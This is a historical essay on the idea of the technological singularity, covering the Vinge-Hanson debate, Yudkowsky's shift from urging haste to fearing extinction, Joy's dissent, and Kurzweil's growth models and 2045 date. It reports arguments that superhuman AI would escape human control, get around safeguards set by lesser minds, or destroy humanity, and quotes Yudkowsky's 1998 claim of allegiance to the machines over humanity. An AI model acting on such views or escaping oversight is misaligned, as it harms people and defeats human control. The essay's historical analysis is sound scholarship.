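The prediction limit drew more criticism than any other part of Vinge's idea. Hanson attacked the comparison between people and goldfish, arguing that goldfish fail to understand people because they cannot think abstractly about anything. Humans have a general language and several sciences of the mind, so he thought they could understand a good deal about minds more capable than their own. He expected the usual "fog of possibilities" rather than a wall across the future.

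In a post included in the selection from the list by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), the programmer Hal Finney argued that even a butterfly has a working model of human beings, which is to avoid anything large. The model is crude but serves the butterfly well, and cockroaches have done even better by living in people's houses. People might likewise predict the few things about superhuman minds that mattered to them. The example also works against Finney, because a simple model can fail when the stakes are highest, as when a cockroach has no way to know from experience that the homeowner has called an exterminator.

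Nielsen observed that a forecast can be useful without being certain. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody knew that Clinton would beat Dole, but it was reasonable to think he very probably would. Physics and computer science also rule out some futures. A superhuman machine presumably could not send signals faster than light, and mathematicians have proved that no computer can solve certain problems efficiently.

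Bostrom made the practical objection that if nothing could be known about the world after the singularity, nobody could have a reason to prefer one way of reaching it to another. This is a serious problem for the strong form of Vinge's claim, since Vinge himself had urged people in 1993 to set the initial conditions with care. Sandberg, whom Broderick quoted, feared that people would treat the singularity like the will of God and feel helpless before it. Hanson complained that many of Vinge's fans rebuked anyone who tried to analyse the world after the singularity, and he asked Vinge to rebuke those fans.

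Vinge partly conceded to Hanson, but he did not rebuke his own fans. He admitted he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, though his intuition still favoured the strong claim. He had come to find a milder picture more plausible, in which the conscious part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person but would act on extraordinarily good intuitions, supplied by processes too large for anyone to follow. He said that if the transition was slow, speculating about such minds would be "a matter of life and death".

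### Objections to a sudden runaway

Hanson also doubted that smarter minds would produce smarter minds ever faster. He thought people imagined an engineer who redesigns herself to be one percent smarter, then uses her improved mind to do it again. The result depends on whether each improvement is harder than the last. Suppose the first takes a year.

| Each further 1 percent improvement is | Time each one takes | Result |
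|---|---|---|
| just as hard as the last | about 1 percent less than the one before | infinite intelligence after 101 years |
| 1 percent harder than the last | always one year | exponential growth |
| 2 percent harder than the last | about 1 percent more than the one before | growth that keeps slowing down |

Only the first row contains a finite-time singularity, and a difference of one percentage point in difficulty removes it. Hanson thought the evidence suggested that improvements get harder, because people make the easy ones first. Schools teach the most valuable ideas early, and later years add less. Computers had made chip designers much more productive for decades, yet chips had kept improving at the same steady rate because the designs had become more difficult too. This is good evidence about human engineers with better tools, but weaker evidence about a mind that can rebuild itself,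 since no pupil or chip designer has been able to do that.

In Yudkowsky's version, engineers working at human speed take two years to double the speed of computers. Once the engineers are computers, the next doubling takes one year, the one after it six months, and so on, so the infinite series of doublings finishes within four years. Von Foerster's population formula follows the same law of growth. Hanson objected that the world's population had tripled since 1930, but the doubling time of computers had not fallen to match. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the scenario only as an illustration and did not think it plausible as it stood. He expected the real event to be faster, because minds would improve in quality as well as speed.

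More argued that the world outside the machine would hold back a very fast mind, which would still have to wait for experiments, raise money and win the cooperation of slower people and companies. He expected such minds to speed the economy up from within, over years or decades, and wrote, "I expect a Surge, not a Singularity." His point is strongest for medicine or manufacturing and weaker for mathematics and software, where a machine can test its ideas without waiting for anybody. This matters because software is what an artificial mind would need to improve. In a June 1998 paper for the *Journal of Transhumanism*, *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998), Hanson had argued that historical trends pointed to a much faster mode of economic growth in about another century and a half.

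Vinge still expected a very quick transition, but said he hoped for a slow one, which would be "ever so much safer". When he then declined to tie his concept to any speed or mechanism, Hanson conceded with "O.K. Uncle" and concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Hanson intended this as a complaint, but it is a fair summary of what Vinge had by then said the word meant.

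### Who wanted it in 1998

The critics of the prediction limit were not worried about the singularity itself. Brin believed in its "high likelihood" partly because he found the alternative "simply too awful to accept". He thought weapons of mass destruction were spreading so fast that people needed to become wiser quickly to survive. Broderick, whose popular book *The Spike* had appeared in Australia in 1997, was amazed that anyone would turn down an indefinitely long life. But in an extract published later, Broderick (2001) still called Vinge's theory "disturbing". Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013) reprinted eight of the commentaries in a book chapter with Hanson's title, but not Yudkowsky's, which was the most enthusiastic.

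Vinge was more hopeful than his 1993 essay suggests, but also more wary than his admirers. With his replies he included a short piece written in 1996 for a British science-fiction convention. In it he set aside his comparison with people's treatment of animals and suggested bacteria instead. Bacteria compete, but they also pass genes to one another, so the losers' solutions survive. If superhuman minds shared knowledge this way, he wrote, theirs "need not be a cruel world". But in the replies he told Brin that his notion of the singularity did not exclude "side-effects such as the destruction of humanity".

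### Yudkowsky in a hurry

Yudkowsky, who had left school early, was seventeen when he announced an essay called "Staring Into the Singularity" on the Extropians' list in November 1996. As a boy he had borrowed Vinge's *True Names* from the library. In a September 1998 post, *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, he recalled finding Vinge's definition of the singularity in the book and thinking, "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life."

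According to the announcement, *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996), the essay explained why discussing life after the singularity was futile. It also supplied an "Interim Meaning of Life", which was "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" Two years later Yudkowsky published *Singularity Analysis* (1998), a series of "educated guesses" about life after the singularity.

He explained the haste in his commentary in Hanson's debate. He defined the singularity by runaway positive feedback, in which minds build better minds, and called it good. He did not know what the ultimate good was, but he argued that superhuman minds would be better able to work it out, more likely to be moved by it and better equipped to achieve it, so creating them was the right step whatever it turned out to be. If they exterminated people, he thought, they would do it for reasons that their victims would accept if they could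 understand them. He warned, "My first allegiance is to the Singularity, not humanity", and said he did not know whether superhuman minds would improve people or take them apart for their atoms.

Yudkowsky accepted everything that had worried Vinge and still urged people to hurry. He also opposed attempts to control the machine. He argued that a programmer who ordered it to serve humans could not stop it from changing what it meant by "serve" or "humans". The only safe course, in his view, was to give it true reasons and let it draw its own conclusions.

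Yudkowsky's argument depends on the assumption, which he acknowledged, that morality consists of truths that a sufficiently intelligent mind will discover and then obey. If morality was arbitrary, he wrote, "I could be suicidally wrong". Bostrom rejected the assumption in a commentary in the same collection. He wrote that it is a mistake to think a sufficiently intelligent being will throw off its goals and choose a worthier one. A superintelligence might try to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible. Bostrom was not alarmed, because he could not see why anyone would build such a thing, and thought that only a serious mistake would give a machine values its makers had not intended. Anyone who agreed with him about goals but expected serious mistakes would have reason to be very frightened.

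Vinge felt "great emotional resonance" with Yudkowsky's commentary and took that as a reason to distrust it. He pointed out that many successful ideologies have included the claim that what is coming is both good and inevitable, and that this combination persuades people whether or not it is true.

Yudkowsky also told the list he thought he could build a superhuman intelligence within five years if he had a computer as powerful as a brain and the resources of a Manhattan Project. He had T-shirts that read "Singularity 2005", and he called 2005 a target rather than a prediction. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) set out the technologies and resources the project would need and proposed an institution to carry it out. Yudkowsky and two supporters founded that institution in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence.

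### Joy's dissent

Three months earlier, the magazine *Wired* had published the best-known protest of the period, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy traced his alarm to 1998, when Ray Kurzweil gave him an advance copy of his next book. The book quoted a passage predicting that people would come to depend on machines so completely that turning them off would amount to suicide. Joy found the passage persuasive, then learned that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who had gravely injured one of Joy's friends.

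In that scenario people lose human primacy although the machines never rebel.

Joy mainly feared that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics could produce things that copy themselves, so that one mistake or one malicious person could do unlimited damage. These dangers would require mostly knowledge, unlike nuclear weapons, which had required rare materials and huge factories. A man-made plague could do the kind of damage he feared without any superhuman mind being involved.

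He also answered Moravec and Minsky, writing that a person who moved into a machine would probably not remain human in any sense we understand, and that "the robots would in no sense be our children". He quoted Moravec's remark that species almost never survive an encounter with superior competitors. Moravec had accepted this, and by 1998 he was describing a future in which old-style humans kept the earth while harsh competition prevailed everywhere else.

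Joy proposed that people give up the most dangerous lines of research. He cited as a precedent the American decision in 1969 to abandon biological weapons, which led to an international treaty. The precedent also weakens his case, because the Soviet Union signed the treaty and secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme. Von Neumann had predicted in 1955 that countries would have a motive to cheat on any such ban.

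On 1 April 2000 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter brought the two sides together at Stanford University for a symposium titled "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" Joy, Kurzweil and Moravec were on the panel. Hofstadter thought scientists should be publicly debating a prospect that serious people had begun to treat as likely.

### Yudkowsky changes his mind

Yudkowsky began to have doubts of his own soon after he founded his institute. In *Creating Friendly AI*, a book-length technical report of 2001, he no longer trusted intelligence to produce benevolence by itself and tried to design a machine with benevolence as a goal. In one failure he described, a machine asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers, converts the solar system into computers to work on the proof and kills everyone in the process. It acts without malice and makes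 no error in its reasoning. Yudkowsky was now treating the danger in Bostrom's park-bench example as one that an engineer might cause by accident.

By May 2004 he was blunter. In "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" he listed the problems that the builders of a superhuman machine would have to solve, and wrote that the hard part was finding a framework for its goals that "doesn't automatically wipe out the human species". He proposed that the machine should work out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, and then act on that. Six years earlier he had promised to side with the machines, but one of his reasons for this proposal was to keep humankind "ultimately in charge of its own destiny".

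In 2004 Yudkowsky still wanted a singularity and still meant to help build one, but he now thought that a machine built without the right goals would kill everyone by default, so reaching the singularity quickly had no value unless people had solved that problem first. Ough, writing two decades later, says that Yudkowsky's excitement about AI "had turned to terror", but the texts of the time show a narrower change. Yudkowsky later told readers of his website to forget the word "singularity" because it had acquired "all sorts of unsavory connotations", and in 2013 the institute took it out of its name.

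In 1996, Yudkowsky first urged people to reach the singularity as fast as possible. Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* brought hope for the singularity to a far larger public in 2005, but the Extropians had held that hope first. By then, the most ardent of them had already decided that hurrying could be fatal.

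## Kurzweil's Singularity and its popular success

Ray Kurzweil had been a successful inventor for 25 years before he started using the word "singularity". His 1976 reading machine turned printed pages into synthetic speech for blind people. In February 2001, Molloy (2001) reposted "The Singularity is Near", a summary of a book Kurzweil was planning, to the Extropians' mailing list. *Kurzweil's law* (2001), a press article from that November, gave 2002 as the book's expected publication year, but it did not come out until September 2005.

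### The definition of 2005

In the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) defines the Singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, "that human life will be irreversibly transformed". He calls the period "neither utopian nor dystopian" and says it will change the ideas that give people's lives meaning, including their idea of death.

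Kurzweil's website also carries Vinge's 1993 essay, under the title *What is the Singularity?* (Vinge, 1993). The table compares the two accounts.

| | Vinge, 1993 | *The Six Epochs*, 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| What the word names | The creation of superhuman intelligence | A period of extremely fast change |
| Cause | Superhuman minds, reached by any of four routes | Exponential progress in information technology |
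| What people can foresee | Very little, because the old models fail | A fair amount, with difficulty |
| Control | From the human point of view, probably lost | People "gain power over our fates" |
| Who leads afterwards | Superhuman minds, perhaps including enhanced people | A civilisation of people merged with machines |
| Good or bad | Anything from extinction to a golden age | "Neither utopian nor dystopian" |
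| Date | 2005 to 2030 | 2045 |

The largest difference is in the first row. Vinge's singularity requires a superhuman mind, but Kurzweil's defining sentence mentions only fast change with deep effects. On its own, that sentence would also fit the Industrial Revolution, which permanently changed human life. *Review of Kurzweil The Singularity is Near*, on the website LessWrong, criticizes his definition as vaguer than earlier ones. Kurzweil is more specific later in the chapter, where he calls the Singularity the culmination of a merger between human thinking and technology.

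He also weakened the prediction limit. He writes that he has found it "difficult, although not impossible" to look beyond the event horizon. He predicts that beyond it, nanobots about the size of blood cells will travel through the brain's capillaries and extend its intelligence. People will live as long as they want, and intelligence will eventually spread through the whole universe.

Kurzweil's claim that the period is neither utopian nor dystopian is hard to accept. The chapter promises an end to ageing and to "age-old human problems", and only one sentence offsets this, by saying that the Singularity will also help people act on their "destructive inclinations".

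Kurzweil reprinted Vinge's warning of "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". He quoted Good's paragraph on the ultraintelligent machine beneath it, but put a full stop where Good had gone on to require that the machine be docile.

### Why his equations never reach infinity

Kurzweil set out the theory behind the book in an essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001). He argued that each generation of technology supplies better tools for making the next, so progress speeds up, and that when one technique reaches its limits, another takes over. He counted five such techniques in computing, from the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 American census to integrated circuits, and expected three-dimensional circuits to be the sixth.

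His mathematical model uses two quantities that change over time t. V is the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to the 2005 book, gives the steps more clearly than the essay does:

1. Computing power is proportional to knowledge: V = c₁W.
2. Knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power: dW/dt = c₂V.
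3. Putting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W.
4. Dividing by W and integrating gives ln W = c₁c₂t + a constant, so W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t).

This is ordinary exponential growth, but the historical data seemed to show something faster. By Kurzweil's count, the computing speed that a dollar buys doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by 2001. He explained this by adding money to the model. If spending on computers, N, also grows exponentially, then N = c₃e^(c₄t), and knowledge grows at the rate c₂NV. The equation becomes dW/dt = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W, and its solution is

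W = A exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)e^(c₄t)], where A is a constant.

Mathematicians call this double-exponential growth, because the exponent itself grows exponentially. W grows extremely fast but is finite on every date, because e^(c₄t) is. The 2001 essay prints the solution as (a^(bt))^(ct), which simplifies to a^(bct²) and grows more slowly. This was probably a notation error, since the curve Kurzweil fitted to the data is a true double exponential.

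In the 2005 chapter, Kurzweil writes that growth rates will "still be finite" but so extreme that history will appear to rupture, at least to people who have not enhanced themselves. His singularity therefore depends partly on how the growth looks to a slower observer.

The weakest assumption is that spending keeps growing exponentially. If spending on computers started at 1 percent of the economy and grew by 10 percent a year while the economy grew by 3 percent, it would take up the whole economy after seventy years. From then on, it could grow no faster than the economy.

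Kurzweil also applied the law to history as a whole, claiming that the rate of progress doubles every decade. The twenty-first century would therefore contain roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. This figure follows if the first decade runs at twice the 2000 rate, the second at four times, and so on up to 1,024 times in the tenth, which adds up to 20,460 years.

To show that the acceleration is real, Kurzweil plotted fifteen lists of milestones, from the origin of life to the World Wide Web, and found that the gaps between milestones shrank on all fifteen. Using many lists reduces the effect of one author's odd choices, but it doesn't remove a bias that all the authors share. People remember recent events in more detail than distant ones, so a list made in any century would probably include more events close to its own time. The physicist Theodore Modis, whose clusters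 of milestones Kurzweil used, argued in 2006 that the growth would level off in an S-shaped curve.

### Moravec's different assumption

Moravec had already found a true finite-time singularity by changing one line of a similar model. *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) assumes that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computer power instead of adding to it. For example, one discovery might halve the work a program needs and another might double the number of circuits on a chip, together making the computer four times as powerful. In suitable units, V = e^W, where V is computer power and W is knowledge.

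While people alone produce knowledge at a steady rate, knowledge is W = t and computer power is V = e^t, so computer power grows exponentially. If computers produce the knowledge instead, then dW/dt = V = e^W. Rearranging gives e^(−W)dW = dt. If t = 0 is the moment when computer power becomes infinite, integrating gives e^(−W) = −t, and so V = −1/t. Von Foerster's population curve has almost the same shape.

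Moravec thought his own assumption "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect. In a 1999 email exchange headed *Re: Hans Moravec*, Hal Finney added that returns would diminish and that computers and people would become harder to coordinate as their numbers grew. But Moravec found that weakening the assumption did not easily remove the singularity. He returned to the problem in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003). The table shows some of the cases his solutions cover, all with knowledge starting at 1.

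| Rate at which knowledge W grows | Solution | When it becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|
| W | e^t | never |
| W(1 + ln W) | e^(e^t − 1) | never |
| W^1.01 | (100/(100 − t))^100 | t = 100 |
| W^1.1 | (10/(10 − t))^10 | t = 10 |
| W² | 1/(1 − t) | t = 1 |

Any power of W even slightly above 1 makes the solution reach infinity at a finite time. At t = 1, the solutions for W and W^1.01 differ by only half a percent, too little for any historical record of knowledge to detect. The data therefore cannot show whether the curve has a singularity. Kurzweil acknowledges in his book's appendix that powers above 1 lead to a singularity, but he chose the second row of the table, partly because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy. That is a good reason to expect an equation with a singularity to fail before it reaches infinity, but it does not show which equation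 holds until then.

### Where 2045 comes from

Kurzweil derived his date by comparing the computing power people can buy with that of human brains:

1. A brain performs about 10^16 calculations per second, so ten billion brains perform 10^26.
2. By the middle of the 2040s, $1,000 buys 10^26 calculations per second.
3. The world spends about a trillion dollars a year on computing, a billion times as much as $1,000.
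4. One year's new computers therefore have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

He thought this would be a "profound and disruptive transformation in human capability", and dated the Singularity to 2045. His formula reaches the figure in the second step in about 2049. For 2045 it gives 2.4 × 10^24 calculations per second, which would give that year's computers about 24 million times the capacity of all brains.

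The choice of a billion matters far more in such a forecast than a difference of four years. The equations give no reason to choose 2045, and AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, finds it unclear why the Singularity should come at a billion-fold multiple. Kurzweil expected machines to match all human brains together by the early 2030s, which would surely be disruptive enough to count.

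The date is less sensitive to errors about the brain's computing power. A full simulation of every neuron might need 10^19 calculations per second, a thousand times Kurzweil's usual estimate. By his formula, that would move the date when a $1,000 computer matches a brain from 2023 to about 2031. Kurzweil acknowledged that fast hardware would also need the right software to produce thought. He expected to get that software by scanning the brain and copying its methods, but his formula covers only the price of computing, so it cannot predict how long that will take.

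### Merging in place of losing control

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil still wrote about loss of control. He said that progress would become too fast for people to follow and would "literally get out of our control", and that the belief that people have a hand "on the plug" would prove to be an illusion. The first chapter of the 2005 book reuses much of the surrounding text but omits these sentences. The cut may have been ordinary editing, but the chapter describes people's relation to their machines with a different emphasis.

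Kurzweil expected people to join their brains to machines until nobody could tell the two apart. "Future machines will be human, even if they are not biological", he writes. Because he uses "human" to include these superhuman minds, humanity keeps its primacy in his account, and there is no separate party to take control from it.

This conclusion holds only if people merge with machines early enough. Kurzweil expected computers to match human intelligence by 2029 and wrote in 2001 that a machine at that level would "necessarily soar past it". He also expected machines to redesign themselves repeatedly, too fast for unaided people to follow. If the merger is complete only around 2045, superhuman machines could exist separately for about fifteen years. People would face Vinge's problem during that time, and merging later could not help them if they had already lost.

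Some people might never merge with machines. Kurzweil says superhuman minds "will appear to be our devoted servants" to those who remain biological, but will spend only a trivial part of their power on serving them. Unaltered people would only seem to be in charge, as in the best case Vinge imagined in 1993.

Kurzweil put the objection into his book. The chapter ends with an imaginary conversation among Molly (a woman of 2004), George (a machine of 2048) and several others. When George says that machines feel reverence for their biological ancestors, Molly replies that she will be his "revered pet". The character representing Kurzweil compares keeping her biological with preserving the rain forest, and Molly points out how badly people have done that. Kurzweil gives Molly the stronger argument but never explains how she could stop George if he changed his mind.

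Vinge's doubts about enhancement apply even to those who do merge. One was that it might create "a rather sinister elite". Kurzweil argued in his book that new technologies soon become cheap enough for almost everyone. But if enhancements double in power each year, someone who starts five years before another person will have 32 times as much power, and will keep that advantage as long as both double at the same rate.

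Vinge also doubted whether a mind that had grown enormously would have any fellow-feeling with the person it had once been. By Kurzweil's figures, the machine part of a mind at least doubles in power every year while the biological part stays the same. If the two begin equal, after twenty years the biological part contributes less than a millionth of the whole. It is then unclear whether the person has become more powerful or a machine has replaced her.

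Merging with machines preserves human control only if the person survives it, and Kurzweil saw this problem too. For the book's fifteenth anniversary, Kurzweil (2020) reprinted an essay in which he asks whether someone whose parts are gradually replaced is still the same person. He reasons that gradual replacement ends in the same state as making a copy and destroying the original, and that it therefore "means the end of me". He then notes that the body already replaces its own particles, and does not resolve the question.

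Kurzweil's account also gives people little control over the process. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical study, points out that he presents the Singularity as inevitable. People may gain power over their bodies and minds, but he does not suggest that they could decide together to stop it.

### Kurzweil on the dangers

The eighth chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* deals with the dangers of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Kurzweil had often appeared in public as the optimist opposite Bill Joy, but he wrote in his 2001 essay that he usually ended up defending Joy's view that the dangers were possible. They disagreed about the remedy. Kurzweil thought giving up whole fields of research would require a totalitarian government and drive the work underground. He accepted limited moratoriums on particular techniques, and wanted far more spending on defences, such as ways to detect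 and treat engineered viruses.

Kurzweil did not simply welcome every advance. In October 2005, a month after the book appeared, he and Joy wrote an article in *The New York Times* criticising the publication of the 1918 influenza virus's genome. They wanted scientists to treat the genome as the design of a weapon.

Kurzweil had no comparable defence, however, against artificial intelligence. He thought that a greater intelligence would always get around safeguards devised by a lesser one, which was also Vinge's argument against confinement. He concluded that the best protection was to strengthen liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge in society, since the machines would develop within it and reflect its values.

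This is only a hope, because machines could understand people's values without sharing them, as with Good's ethical machines. Kurzweil could answer that the machines would be parts of people, but then his defence against dangerous AI depends on people and machines merging in time.

### What changed in the 2024 book

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept both dates, 2029 for human-level AI and about 2045 for the Singularity. He also kept a chapter on dangers, "Peril", which takes up twenty of the text's nearly three hundred pages. In 2005 he had only expected people to merge with AI during the Singularity, but he now defines the Singularity as that merger. He writes that people will "merge with AI" and give themselves millions of times the computing power of their brains, and that "this event is what I mean by the Singularity".

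If machines far more intelligent than people took charge of the world and nobody merged with them, the singularity would have happened by Vinge's definition. It would probably also have happened by Kurzweil's 2005 definition, since human life would have changed rapidly and permanently. His 2024 definition excludes this outcome, however much life changes, even though it is the one that worried earlier writers most.

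Kurzweil now calls the word "singularity" a metaphor for people's present inability to understand such a shift, and promises that they will enhance their minds "quickly enough to adapt". He is less certain about the machines. In an interview with the NZ Herald, he says "we can't anticipate" what something thousands or millions of times more powerful than the brain will do.

In the new book, Kurzweil also reports that a dollar, adjusted for inflation, bought about 11,200 times as much computing power in 2023 as it had when *The Singularity Is Near* appeared in 2005. By his 2005 formula, the increase should have been about 220,000-fold. Computing power per dollar doubled roughly every sixteen months, more slowly than the one-year doubling he had reported in 2001. He now describes the long-term trend as a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale, meaning ordinary exponential growth without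 the second exponential.

### A school, a magazine cover and two films

By 2020 *The Singularity Is Near* had sold 255,000 copies and appeared in 17 languages, according to Kurzweil's website. Its ideas also reached people who had not read it.

In September 2008 Kurzweil and Peter Diamandis, the founder of the XPRIZE competitions, held a founding meeting for Singularity University at NASA's Ames Research Center in California. They announced the school in February 2009 and taught the first class of forty students that summer, for a fee of $25,000 each. The school was not accredited. It aimed to teach future leaders to apply fast-improving technologies to major problems such as hunger and disease, and students devised projects meant to help a billion people within ten years.

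The word "singularity" in the school's name had little to do with superhuman minds. A student could learn about cheap solar panels or gene sequencing and start a useful company without ever considering whether machines might one day outthink people. Yudkowsky's institute used the same word for its yearly Singularity Summit, where Kurzweil also spoke.

In February 2011 *Time* magazine put the idea on its cover with the headline "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal". The headline used Kurzweil's date and his promise of long life but left out the machines. Lev Grossman's article was less one-sided and mentioned that computers might turn on humanity and destroy it.

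Barry Ptolemy's documentary about Kurzweil, *Transcendent Man*, premiered in 2009. Kurzweil's own film of *The Singularity Is Near* reached festivals in 2010 and general release in July 2012. It combines interviews with a story about Ramona, his computer-generated alter ego, who becomes a thinking being. At the end of 2012, Google, one of the companies most likely to build the kind of AI he had predicted, hired him as a director of engineering.

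### Why it appealed

Many critics have explained the singularity's appeal as religious. A character in Ken MacLeod's 1998 novel *The Cassini Division* calls it "the Rapture for nerds", a reference to the belief that Christ will lift the faithful to heaven. Much of Kurzweil's writing fits the comparison. He wrote of overcoming death, titled his last epoch "The Universe Wakes Up" and described the spread of intelligence as the universe's destiny.

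The scholar of religion Robert Geraci developed the comparison in his 2010 book *Apocalyptic AI*. He found that Moravec and Kurzweil follow the pattern of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses, in which believers feel trapped in a corrupt world and expect to live in purified bodies in a new one. In the modern version, a computer replaces the purified body and evolution takes the role of God. Geraci also argued that such books bring prestige and funding to robotics and AI research.

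Some religious readers have themselves linked the singularity to religion. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Accelerating Change* places Kurzweil's and Vinge's ideas in a tradition of sacred stories about history speeding up towards its fulfilment.

Kurzweil replied that his view had a practical origin. As an inventor, he needed to know what technology would be available when he finished a product, so he began to chart trends. In an essay on his website, he says that his picture of the future "really falls out of these models" and did not come from a preconceived notion. The reply is partly fair, because a forecast that resembles a religious hope may still be correct. But the models forecast only the price of computing, not whether people will merge with their machines, live as long as they want or be glad of the result.

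The religious explanation also only partly fits Vinge's essay, which describes a new era that ends the old world, as an apocalypse does, but does not promise salvation. A religious pattern can therefore explain why a story about the end of the human era attracts readers, but it cannot by itself explain why Kurzweil's version is hopeful.

Commercial interest is another possible explanation. A school can charge executives for advice on how to profit from rapid change, but it would have trouble selling them a course on human extinction. Kurzweil also sold vitamins and other supplements with the doctor Terry Grossman, his co-author on a book about living "long enough to live forever". Customers who believed that medicine would soon stop ageing had more reason to buy them.

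Kurzweil's defence of his motives applies here too, since he had charted technology long before he sold supplements. Frightening accounts of technology also sell well. Joy's article in *Wired* was among the most discussed magazine pieces of its time, and films about murderous robots have earned far more than either film about Kurzweil. Commercial interest probably explains the tone of the courses better than it explains the popularity of the idea.

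In a 2024 paper in *First Monday*, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres offered a political explanation. They placed the belief in a coming singularity in a "bundle" of movements that also includes transhumanism, Extropianism and effective altruism. They traced these movements to early twentieth-century eugenics, which aimed to improve the human stock by controlling who had children, and argued that the same ideal now drives the race to build artificial general intelligence. On their account, the idea of the singularity appeals to wealthy technologists because it presents their projects as the salvation of humanity, while other people bear the harm.

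In 2023, the sociologist James Hughes, himself a transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh had objected that an earlier version of the argument treats people with very different politics as one movement and overlooks transhumanists on the left, who want enhancements for everyone. The bundle also contains both Kurzweil, who welcomed the singularity, and Yudkowsky, who came to fear that it would kill everyone, and shared ancestry can't explain that difference. Gebru and Torres make a stronger point when they ask who would benefit, a question close to the one behind Vinge's "sinister elite".

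### Did Kurzweil change the meaning?

There is fairly good evidence that Kurzweil changed the popular definition. The date 2045 comes from his own choice of threshold, so an article that gives it almost certainly took it from him, directly or indirectly. PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045* explains the Singularity as "the melding of human consciousness and AI", and the NZ Herald calls it the moment when people will merge with artificial intelligence. Neither definition is Vinge's. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of* even says, wrongly, that Kurzweil named the Singularity.

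These examples come mostly from articles about Kurzweil, which naturally use his definition. To measure how far it spread, someone would have to record how each article in a large sample from before and after 2005 defines the word and whether it presents the event as good. Sales and magazine covers show that many people came across his version, but not how many adopted it.

The evidence that he made people hopeful is weaker, since the Extropians had welcomed the singularity before he used the word. Some readers also accepted his date without sharing his optimism. HowStuffWorks' *The Singularity by 2045, Plus 6 Other Ray Kurzweil Predictions* cites Kurzweil as its authority and jokes that by 2045 people will be "second-banana" to machines and that robots will "rule us all".

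## Philosophers and safety researchers separate the meanings, 2007–2022

By 2007 writers were using "singularity" for Kurzweil's curves, Vinge's prediction limit and Good's intelligence explosion, sometimes all in one article. Anyone arguing about one of these ideas first had to say which one they meant. Over the next few years several people did so carefully, and some of those who most feared losing control of the machines eventually stopped using the word.

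### Three schools

In September 2007, Yudkowsky (2007) complained on his institute's blog that people were mashing three separate schools of thought into "Singularity paste". He distinguished each school's core claim, which he thought fairly modest, from its strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Main advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so people should expect more change than they have seen in their own lives | Progress follows smooth curves, so people can date future inventions fairly precisely | Kurzweil |
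| Event horizon | Minds that improve on human intelligence will make the future stranger than most science fiction | Nobody can predict anything about the world after such minds exist | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can make still smarter minds, which creates a feedback loop | The loop runs away and produces superintelligence before it meets any physical limit | Good, Yudkowsky |

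The core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. Suppose a forecaster expects machines to outthink people by 2050, yet extends today's trend in computer chips to 2099. If the event-horizon school is right, she can't know what those machines will do with chips. If the intelligence-explosion school is right, they will improve chips much faster than she projects. Those two schools also disagree, since someone who thinks the future is absolutely unpredictable can't consistently predict that it will contain minds near the limits of physics.

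Yudkowsky compared the runaway to a nuclear chain reaction. It keeps growing only if each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average is 0.9, the process dies out after ten improvements in all, counting the first. If it is 1.1, the rounds keep growing, and the fiftieth alone contains 117 improvements. He gave no evidence about whether the real average is above or below 1.

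None of the schools' claims, in either version, covers whether people control the machines. By 2007 Yudkowsky had believed for several years that a carelessly built superintelligence would kill everyone, so he had good reason to include the danger in the definition if he thought it belonged there. He also insisted that a thesis needs premises and a conclusion, and he objected to an old Extropian definition of the singularity as the time when technology develops fastest, because nothing interesting followed from it. By that standard, anyone who claims that people will lose control of the machines has to argue for it rather than make it part of the definition.

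He said the original meaning was Vinge's event horizon. This is roughly right, though Vinge never took quite as absolute a position as the strong claim, and in 1998 he admitted that he had no decisive argument for it.

### Sandberg's nine meanings

Anders Sandberg, the former Extropian, had by then joined the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research group at Oxford. In *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2010), he found nine meanings of the term in the literature.

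| Meaning | Advocates |
|---|---|
| Accelerating change: technology grows exponentially or faster | Kurzweil, John Smart |
| Self-improving technology: better tools speed up the making of better tools | Gary Flake |
| Intelligence explosion: smarter systems improve themselves | Good, Yudkowsky |
| Emergence of superintelligence | The Singularity Institute |
| Prediction horizon: people cannot foresee what follows | Vinge |
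| Phase transition: a new form of organisation appears, for example when artificial minds succeed humanity | Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, Valentin Turchin, Francis Heylighen |
| Complexity disaster: growing interconnection makes society richer but less stable, until a crisis | Didier Sornette, Geoffrey West |
| Inflexion point: growth stops speeding up and starts to slow down | Theodore Modis |
| Infinite progress: some quantity becomes infinite on a definite date | Few, if any |

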